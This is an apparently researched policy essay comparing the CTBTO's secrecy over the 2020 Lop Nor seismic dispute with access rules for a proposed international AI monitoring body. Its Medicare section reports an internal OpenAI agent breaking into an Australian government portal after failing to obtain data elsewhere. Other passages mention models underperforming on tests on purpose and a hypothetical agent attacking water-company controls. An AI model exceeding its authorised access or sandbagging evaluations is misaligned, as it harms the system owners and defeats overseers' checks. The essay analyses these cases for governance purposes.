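JIIA finds it unclear why the CTBTO changed its account and suggests that Washington may have been in touch with the Secretariat, since Floyd's second statement came out on the same day as Yeaw's evidence. A simpler explanation is that the Secretariat's staff may not have looked closely at such weak signals until they knew the exact minute to check, which Yeaw had just made public. Floyd's second statement, a reply to journalists, began with that minute.

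*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that the IDC's ordinary bulletin listed only one event that day in a large area around Lop Nor, an earthquake at 10:38. The bulletin normally requires an event to be recorded by at least three stations, and the 09:18 signals were clear at only one. A government that relied on the bulletin would therefore have seen nothing unusual, and only someone with the raw data could have found the signals.

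### What independent analysts could check

NORSAR published the most useful assessment on 19 February. It found the signal for itself and noted that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But it warned that natural earthquakes can look the same, particularly when there is only one good station. It concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, had told Brumfiel much the same two days earlier. NORSAR is independent of the US and Chinese governments, but as Norway's National Data Centre it can use all the CTBTO's data.

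Analysts without that access had less evidence. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared satellite images of the northern tunnels at Lop Nor from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched public earthquake catalogues and found no event at the test site. The closest match was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away, more than an hour after the alleged test. Two images of one part of a huge site could hardly settle the question, and Rodgers and Bermudez concluded that the open evidence neither supported nor disproved the accusation.

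The event's absence from the catalogues means little, since only one station recorded it well. Someone with the recordings can at least look at the minute in question.

Kitov used the network's recordings to look for events that the IDC had missed. He searched 21 to 23 June 2020 by template matching, as in the Sea of Okhotsk study, with 76 known events in the region as templates. This method can reduce the size of the smallest detectable event by a factor of about ten. He had only the date, not the time. His software found 30 events, 20 of them between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested mining and other industrial work. No analyst had reviewed any of the 30, and he did not identify any as a nuclear test. The paper maps the events but does not list their times, so readers cannot tell whether one of them matches 09:18.

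Outsiders may have a better option at Makanchi itself. EMSC, a European earthquake centre, published a table of readings for the 10:38 earthquake that includes both the treaty's array and a second station, MAKZ, roughly 20 kilometres from it. MAKZ belongs to the open Global Seismographic Network, but a single station is less sensitive than an array. Kitov gives an array's ideal gain as the square root of the number of its instruments, so 16 instruments would ideally be four times as sensitive as one. A signal that was weak on the array could be lost in the noise at MAKZ.

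Outsiders can also check the coordinates that the CTBTO published for the two signals, which are about 59 kilometres apart. SWP suggests that the first signal was an explosion and the second the collapse of the cavity, in which case both should have come from the same place. But seen from Makanchi, some 870 kilometres away, the two points differ in direction by only about four degrees, and an error of that size is quite possible with such weak signals. The coordinates therefore neither rule out a collapse nor support one. JIIA puts both points well over 100 kilometres from the test site, while SWP puts the event directly beneath it, and neither can be sure with data from only one station.

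Independent seismologists can do much better with larger events. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that recordings of a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of Chinese nuclear tests. They had clear signals recorded in central Asia and Alaska. The 2020 event was roughly two magnitude units smaller, so it moved the ground only about a hundredth as much.

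This work can also carry personal risks. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, has been detained in China since November 2024 on spying charges, according to his supporters and a US senator who calls the detention wrongful (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026, *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*). His detention began before the dispute over June 2020 became public, and nothing suggests a direct connection. Still, other specialists with family or colleagues in China may hesitate to comment on Lop Nor.

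### How the dispute stands

Nobody has settled the question. SWP wrote in August 2026 that the seismic evidence was inconclusive but that Germany should take the accusation seriously, partly because China had offered no convincing explanation. The lack of a convincing explanation is a weak reason for suspicion, since an innocent government might have no record of what caused a tiny tremor in the desert. China's secrecy about Lop Nor is a better reason, as is its refusal of an American invitation to send observers to the Nevada test site, although Russia also refused.

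On 9 October, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that the available data were inconclusive and that nobody had independently confirmed the American claims. On 30 September, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its methods for detecting decoupled nuclear tests, as Singh (2026) reported for Reuters in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*.

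The CTBTO has become more open about its limits. According to Rudaw, Floyd said in April that his staff were "way less confident" about explosions below 500 tonnes. In his February address to the Conference on Disarmament, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), he said the network was "never meant to stand alone", but the treaty's other checks, such as inspections, are not yet available. According to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), the CTBTO was rehearsing an inspection in Namibia in November with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia.

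### Does neutrality require secrecy?

The CTBTO leaves the final judgement to its member states, so the public has to decide which government to believe. In 2026 the choice was between an American government that had announced a return to nuclear testing and a Chinese one that reveals very little about its test site. Both had an interest in the answer, and both relied on the CTBTO, with Yeaw citing its station and Li citing its head. People without access to the recordings could not tell which of them was using the evidence fairly.

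The best argument for keeping the CTBTO neutral is that it depends on rivals for its data. Russia, China and the United States all host stations. Ryabkov's reply in 2019 was a reminder that a host can stop sending data, and the treaty that would prevent this is not in force. If the Secretariat announced that China had probably tested a weapon, China could close its stations, and every other government would lose the data from them. A finding in China's favour might annoy the United States, which pays part of the budget and in August had still not paid its 2026 contribution. SWP reports the missing payment but does not connect it with the dispute.

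The CTBTO's neutrality may have helped it keep Russia's cooperation. Two of the four silent Russian stations were transmitting again within about a week, after the CTBTO had publicly treated the gaps as a technical problem, and Russian experts were still taking part in its exercises in 2026. But neutrality did not prevent the gaps, and it is impossible to say what Russia would have done if Zerbo had accused it of hiding something.

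This is a good argument against issuing verdicts, but it does not justify withholding recordings. The CTBTO could have published the Makanchi data for the morning of 22 June 2020 without commenting on the cause. That would arguably have been more neutral than Floyd's first statement, which China used as a verdict. The recordings were more than five years old by then, so they could not have helped anyone plan a secret test or revealed anything of commercial value. The public might have misread them, but governments were already giving it two contradictory readings.

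If the Secretariat released recordings during a dispute, Kazakhstan, as the host, might object, and the accused state could complain that it had been singled out. A standing rule would largely avoid both problems. The member states could agree, for example, to publish all seismic recordings after a year, with exceptions for hosts that objected in advance. The Secretariat would then not have to decide which accusations justified a release.

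Publishing the data would probably not have shown whether China tested a weapon, because NORSAR had all the data and could not tell. But outsiders could have checked that the evidence was ambiguous and compared the signals with decades of recordings of earthquakes and mine blasts in the same region. Yeaw would have found it harder to describe the evidence as nearly conclusive.

The xenon measurements from the following weeks would be worth releasing too. JIIA notes that nobody has announced a detection of radioactivity from the alleged test, but outsiders cannot see what the stations recorded. A clear detection could have strengthened the American case considerably, but the lack of one would not have cleared China, because a deep cavity can trap the gas.

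## Access rules for an international AI monitoring body

No international organisation checks whether states and companies keep to agreed limits on AI. Researchers have proposed several such bodies since 2025, often modelled on a nuclear agency. Governments that created one would have to decide who could see its data. The CTBTO's history is a reason to decide carefully at the start, because its member states still apply the interim access rules they adopted in 1998 and 2000.

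Today's arrangements are much more modest. A United Nations panel of scientists assesses the opportunities and risks of AI, which is a different job from finding out whether one company broke a rule. The panel's purpose is to give governments "a shared evidence base", in the words of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026).

The United States and China have also agreed to warn each other of AI incidents through a "bilateral communication channel", according to announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). But the presidents' summit in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust as an obstacle. In November,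 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). It would cover serious incidents involving either country's models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

The wording both governments published describes a communication line between the two of them. If an American AI model attacked a hospital in Brazil, Brazil would have to rely on one of those governments, or on the company, to pass on the warning.

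### What the proposals say about secrecy and publication

Some proposals use the CTBTO as a technical model. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes a "Global AI Monitoring Network" that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. As in the test ban system, remote monitoring would run continuously and inspectors would visit when something looked wrong. The paper recommends that governments share information to build trust, but it does not say whether scientists or the public could see any of it.

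Other writers use the CTBTO's monitoring network to make narrower points that don't depend on who sees the results. Panda and McKeon's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) gives the network as an example of entirely remote verification, at the opposite extreme from treaties with very intrusive inspections. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites it as evidence that rival states can develop verification tools together.

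Confidentiality gets much more attention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest set of rules. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability. Under the draft, the United States and China would govern a coalition of states, and a technical body would collect the data. The body would have to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, but it would also have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, unfiltered.

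No other country has a matching guarantee in that article. The two powers can choose to share sensitive information with selected governments during their deliberations. The test ban treaty, by contrast, gives the smallest member state the same right to the data as China. The difference is understandable, because the draft depends on persuading the two leading AI powers to join, but it would leave most members relying on what those two rivals tell them.

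The draft also requires a public statement from any state that sabotages or attacks AI facilities to stop a violation. The statement must give the purpose of the operation, its targets and when it will end, but it does not have to include the evidence. The public would learn what the state had attacked, possibly only afterwards, but could not check whether the accusation was true.

Several proposals try to limit how much inspectors learn. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could examine a few randomly chosen racks of chips in a data centre, solely to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an American-Chinese secretariat that would receive "narrowly specified" reports of chip use. Daley warns that each additional check may expose something of strategic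 value, but that limiting this exposure leaves more doubt about compliance.

AI monitoring may never have a single international body with one set of access rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports the view that AI governance may develop as a patchwork of overlapping institutions. In that case, an incident report might be secret at one institution and public at another, much as a seismic recording that is closed in Vienna can be open in an American archive.

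### Four kinds of data

**Chips and electricity.** The body would probably want to know how many AI chips each country had, where they were and how much power they used. Armed forces have the most to lose from publication. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that militaries that depend on AI will not want rivals to know where all their chips are, since an attacker could use that information to choose targets. Access to the data would help smaller governments without spy satellites, researchers who estimate how fast AI is growing, and people near a planned data centre who want to know how much electricity it will use.

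National totals without addresses would serve many of these purposes. Harack and colleagues also note that a check does not reduce a state's security if its rivals already know everything the check would reveal. The same reasoning applies to the closed seismometers in Guadeloupe, which have a public instrument beside them. A very large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, so keeping its existence secret protects little.

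A training run is the long computation that creates or improves an AI model. Scher and colleagues' draft bans runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and requires developers to report any run above 10²² before it starts. The report must include all the training code and data. Inspectors would examine this material under supervision and could not take copies out of the building.

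Publishing a full report could do serious harm. A competitor could copy methods that were expensive to develop, and the data might include private information about users. The report could also defeat the purpose of the agreement by showing readers how to build the restricted models. But people who want to know whether the limits are working do not need the code. A public register could list the developer's name, the date, the number of calculations and whether the inspectors had approved the run. Companies that kept to the limits would especially want this register, because they would want to know that their competitors were doing the same.

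**Test results.** The body might test whether a model can help to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Criminals could use a detailed result as a guide, and an enemy could learn from a military model's results what the model can and cannot do. A summary carries much less risk. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes results from tests in which AI models try to break into simulated company networks. People who defend networks can use these results to judge how serious the threat is, without attackers learning the method.

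The test questions may have to stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Harack and colleagues recommend combining "transparent infrastructure" with "secret test content", so that everyone can see how the testing system works but not the questions. Outsiders could then check the procedure even if they could not repeat the test.

Test results are also easy to misread. Inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material, but AI capabilities "have no equivalent", according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Completing a dangerous task shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may have been asked in the wrong way, or may have underperformed on purpose. If the body announced finding no dangerous capability, a company would quote this as proof of safety, much as China's ambassador quoted the CTBTO's first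 statement about June 2020.

**Incidents.** These reports would describe cases in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its limits. They are the most urgent of the four and probably the most dangerous to publish immediately, because others could use the log of a successful attack to repeat it. The victim may not want customers to know, and the developer may face lawsuits. But anyone using the same vulnerable software needs a warning as soon as possible, and most of those users will be companies, hospitals and local authorities without access to an intergovernmental database.

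### Evidence that only companies have

The main weakness in any comparison between the CTBTO and an AI monitoring body is that anyone with a seismometer can record an earthquake, but nobody outside an AI company can record what happens on its computers. Outsiders would find it harder to check a secretive AI body, because they could not compare its statements with measurements of their own. Openness could also do more harm, because training code is a trade secret, unlike an earthquake recording.

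*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper about controlling attempts to cool the planet, notes that the test ban network detects explosions directly, whereas most comparable agreements check figures that governments report about themselves. An AI monitoring body would also mostly check reports, comparing them with whatever it could observe from outside and sending inspectors to resolve the differences.

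Outsiders could still gather limited evidence themselves. Anyone can test a model that a company has released, and satellite images and electricity records can show where a large data centre is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that there is "a large leap" from finding a data centre to learning what it does, and that examining public products would miss violations that never reach the public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise rates secret internal models as harder to monitor than released ones.

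The thresholds in the draft treaty show how little might be visible. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Together these can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Assuming that they work at half that speed in practice, a run just large enough to need reporting would take:

10²² ÷ (0.5 × 1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.27 million seconds, or about 15 days

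The chips would use roughly 11 kilowatts, about as much as a powerful electric shower, which is too little to show up in satellite images or stand out to a power company. A run at the upper limit of 10²⁴ calculations would take the same cluster about four years, so anyone who wanted to finish much sooner would need far more chips and would be easier to find. As with nuclear tests, outside evidence is therefore much better at revealing large violations than small ones.

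The comparison with earthquakes also makes the CTBTO look more open to checking than it is, because seismic data is the easiest for outsiders to check. AI evidence is more like the xenon measurements, which have hardly any public substitutes. The founders of an AI body should therefore expect most of its data to be as hard for outsiders to check as the CTBTO's radionuclide data.

A missing report would also be harder to notice than a silent monitoring station. Government analysts could see in 2019 that Russian stations had gone silent because they knew which stations should have been sending data. If a company never reports an incident, no gap appears. A monitoring body could make some omissions visible by publishing which reports each company owes on fixed dates, such as a quarterly count of its chips, and whether they arrived on time. This would reveal no trade secrets, but it would not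 help detect unreported incidents, because incidents have no timetable.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

A 2026 case in Australia shows how long important evidence can stay inside a company. On 19 June, an AI agent at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked a public model's usual safeguards, so nobody outside the company could have tested it beforehand.

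Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that later became public. The table lists the main dates and the prime minister's public criticism of the company.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
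| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| By 24 September | The prime minister criticises OpenAI publicly | 97 |
| 23 November | The government releases the emails and messages | 157 |

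*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, and that three other government systems may have been compromised.

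Better access rules would have fixed only some of the causes of the delay. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs, so it may not have known about it for much of the first 54 days. In that case, a monitoring body would have had no report to pass on. The next 29 days are much harder to excuse. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of recording the incident, Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did.

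The Australian government then delayed the response further. OpenAI had written to an address for public tip-offs, where the message sat for almost 36 hours, and senior officials heard nothing for nine days. An AI monitoring body would need a named contact on duty day and night in each country, or a warning sent quickly could still go unread.

Services Australia owned the server, but it seems not to have noticed the break-in until OpenAI's email arrived. This weakens the hope that victims will provide an independent check on AI companies. OpenAI reviewed the incident and told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Services Australia could examine its server for traces, but only OpenAI had the agent's log.

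OpenAI has also published accounts of other cases in which its agents misbehaved. Outsiders could hardly have got this information elsewhere, but the company writes the accounts and keeps the records needed to check them. The Australian public learned more about its government's handling of the breach because a senator requested the documents and a minister released them. No comparable request could have produced OpenAI's internal messages. National openness laws and parliaments can therefore make up for some secrecy, though mainly secrecy within governments.

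### One incident under five access rules

To compare the possible rules, suppose that on 1 March an unreleased AI agent in Country A breaks into the pump controls of a water company in Country B. Water companies in 30 other countries use the same software. The AI company discovers the break-in on 11 March and immediately sends the monitoring body the agent's full log, which shows every step of the attack. The software's maker does not fix the flaw until 10 April.

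Under all five rules, member governments receive the company's report on 11 March, and the last four rules each add to this. The table assumes that researchers apply on the first day and wait four weeks for approval, the longest the CTBTO tells its own applicants a response may take. It also assumes that delayed release takes a year, and that an emergency clause requires a warning to users of the software within one day and a public summary within three days.

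| Access rule | Other water companies | Independent researchers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| States only | When a government tells them | Nothing, unless a government publishes | Nothing, unless a government publishes |
| Vetted researchers | When a government tells them | Full log on 8 April | Findings, months later |
| Delayed release | When a government tells them | Full log the following March | Full log the following March |
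| Emergency clause | Warning on 12 March | Summary on 14 March | Summary on 14 March |
| Members may publish their own data | When Country B publishes | Country B's evidence, when it publishes | Country B's evidence, when it publishes |

Under a states-only rule, Country B learns of the attack quickly, which is a great improvement on what happened to Australia. But every other member also gets working instructions for attacking water companies, a month before the flaw is fixed. The CTBTO can give the same seismogram to rival governments without making an explosion more likely. An AI body that gave all its members the same data might help one of them attack another. It would be safer to send the full log to Country B and the software's maker, and to give everyone else a warning that leaves out the method.

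Water companies depend on their governments to pass that warning on. Some would do so within hours, while others might classify it. A government with its own hacking unit might have a reason to keep quiet, because it could use the flaw until someone fixed it.

**Vetted researchers.** Specialists with the full log could work out whether the agent had found the flaw by chance or through a systematic search, and whether earlier tests had contained warning signs, but they would be too late to protect anyone. If researchers had to make individual applications, they would also need to know that the incident had happened, so the body would have to publish at least a list of its incident reports. Approving a group of researchers in advance would work better. If the body copied the CTBTO's contracts, it would also review their papers before publication, which would create a conflict of interest if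 they concluded that the body had missed something.

The monitoring body could release each log after a year, when the software has been fixed and the log is much less dangerous. Anyone could then study it, including people no committee would have approved. Because the release date is set in advance, nobody has to decide whether a particular release would embarrass a powerful member.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, however, that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so after a one-year delay the company might already have replaced the agent that outsiders wanted to study. The body could instead release the log 90 days after the flaw was fixed, with a one-year deadline in case the repair was slow. In the invented case, the log would come out on 9 July. Training code would need a much longer delay, or a permanent exception, because it might remain valuable after the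 flaw was fixed.

**An emergency clause** would help the water companies more than any other rule. It would also keep the monitoring body out of the CTBTO's position in 2011, when the CTBTO had relevant measurements but no mandate to publish them.

Deciding what counts as an emergency is hard. The origin of an AI attack may be much less obvious than that of the Fukushima fallout, and Country A might dispute it. A clause that required a vote would give Country A time to object. The trigger should therefore be something that officials can check without blaming anyone, such as evidence that an AI system has entered a computer system outside the company without permission. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly argue that unusual computer activity should trigger inspections automatically, because states often avoid accusing a country that has a powerful friend.

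The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body change certain technical limits immediately where delay would be a security risk. The change lasts for 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer. The draft could give the head a similar emergency power to issue warnings. Unlike a change to a technical limit, a warning can't be reversed once people have heard it, so the clause would have to specify in advance what a warning may contain.

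**Members could have a right to publish their own data.** Country B could then tell the public about the attack the day it found out, without anyone else's permission, just as Australia, Britain and the United States can publish recordings from their own hydrophones. But Country B has only the traces the agent left on the water company's computers. Country A's company has the log that explains the attack, and Country A may want to protect a successful business.

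Ownership of the evidence is also less clear than it is for a monitoring station. The company in Country A might have run the agent on chips in a third country. All three governments could then claim some of the evidence, and the company would probably claim most of it. The rule would need to specify whose consent is required. It should not allow a member to publish everything it receives from others, as Austria did with radiation measurements in 2011, because one angry government could then reveal the trade secrets of a rival's entire industry.

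These rules can be combined. In the invented incident, an emergency clause would give people a warning they can act on, and delayed release would let them check later whether it was accurate. If the body failed to issue the warning, the right to publish would still allow Country B to do so.

### The case for secrecy

Companies know far more about their AI systems than any inspector could learn, so a monitoring body would depend on their honesty. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its own records. If every such discovery led to headlines and a rebuke from a prime minister, another company might decide not to search, and publishing incident reports could then leave the public knowing less.

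This is a serious objection to publishing everything at once, but it is less convincing as a reason for permanent secrecy, because a company also has little reason to search if it expects only a few governments to find out what it missed. The body could publish a summary immediately and the details later, and punish concealment more severely than the incident itself. With a public register, people would also notice if one company had reported twenty incidents and a competitor of similar size had reported none, and they would ask whether the competitor was looking.

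Supporters of secrecy can also argue that openness risks spreading the technology. Under the draft treaty, publishing prohibited AI research is a violation, so a monitoring body that released training code would break the rules it was supposed to enforce. Harack and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. It has no formal verification system, partly because effective checks would have meant collecting information about the civilian biotechnology industry. If AI companies feared that monitoring would expose their commercial secrets, governments might end up with no monitoring at all.

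These fears justify protecting code, model files and attack methods, but they do not apply to the number of reports a company has filed or the date of an incident. Restricting data to governments would also not fully protect the valuable material. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both receive everything, and each has companies that compete with the other's. An AI body with rules like the CTBTO's could keep training secrets from university researchers but give them to the governments most able to use them.

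### The case for openness

A future dispute over AI could resemble the one over Lop Nor, but with less evidence. The United States might accuse China of carrying out a huge secret training run, and China might deny it. In the Lop Nor dispute, Norway's NORSAR was able to examine the seismic data in 2026 and tell the public that they were inconclusive. If an AI monitoring system guaranteed full data only to the two governments in the dispute, no third country could be sure of being able to do the same. The public and most of the agreement's members would have to decide which of the two governments to believe, though both would have a stake in the dispute.

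Publishing the evidence might not settle the matter. Most readers could not interpret logs from a large data centre, and many of the people who could work for AI companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers at leading companies at $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for international inspectors, so independent experts may be scarce. Ambiguous evidence could also weaken support for the agreement. Daley warns that domestic opponents could use any remaining uncertainty to demand more and more checks. In 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests.

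Secrecy did not prevent governments from arguing in public over the ambiguous evidence about Lop Nor. Where an AI monitoring body's records had to stay closed, a reasonable compromise would be a standing group of experts from several countries, with access to the records and the right to publish its conclusions. The monitoring body could check the group's reports for trade secrets and security flaws, but should not be able to change the findings.

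Leaks to the press would be a poor substitute. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would protect people who report violations to the coalition or to a member government. It would not clearly protect an engineer who went to a newspaper because both had ignored the warning.

Technology could ease some of these conflicts. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) predicts that verification will help where commercial confidentiality hinders trust. One method Harack and colleagues propose is a data centre that rival states have all inspected, where a program could examine sensitive records without revealing them. In the simplest version, a company would submit its logs and the states would learn only whether it had kept to the limit.

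This would protect secrets very well, but it could leave nothing to re-examine. Researchers can still search the CTBTO's recordings from 2020 because the organisation kept them. If an AI monitoring body stored only a yes or a no, a mistake in the program might never be discovered. Companies could keep the full records and give the body a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. The body would then hold no trade secrets, and inspectors or approved researchers could later ask for the original and confirm that it was unchanged. Governments would have to require this from the beginning, because a company cannot produce a record it has already deleted.
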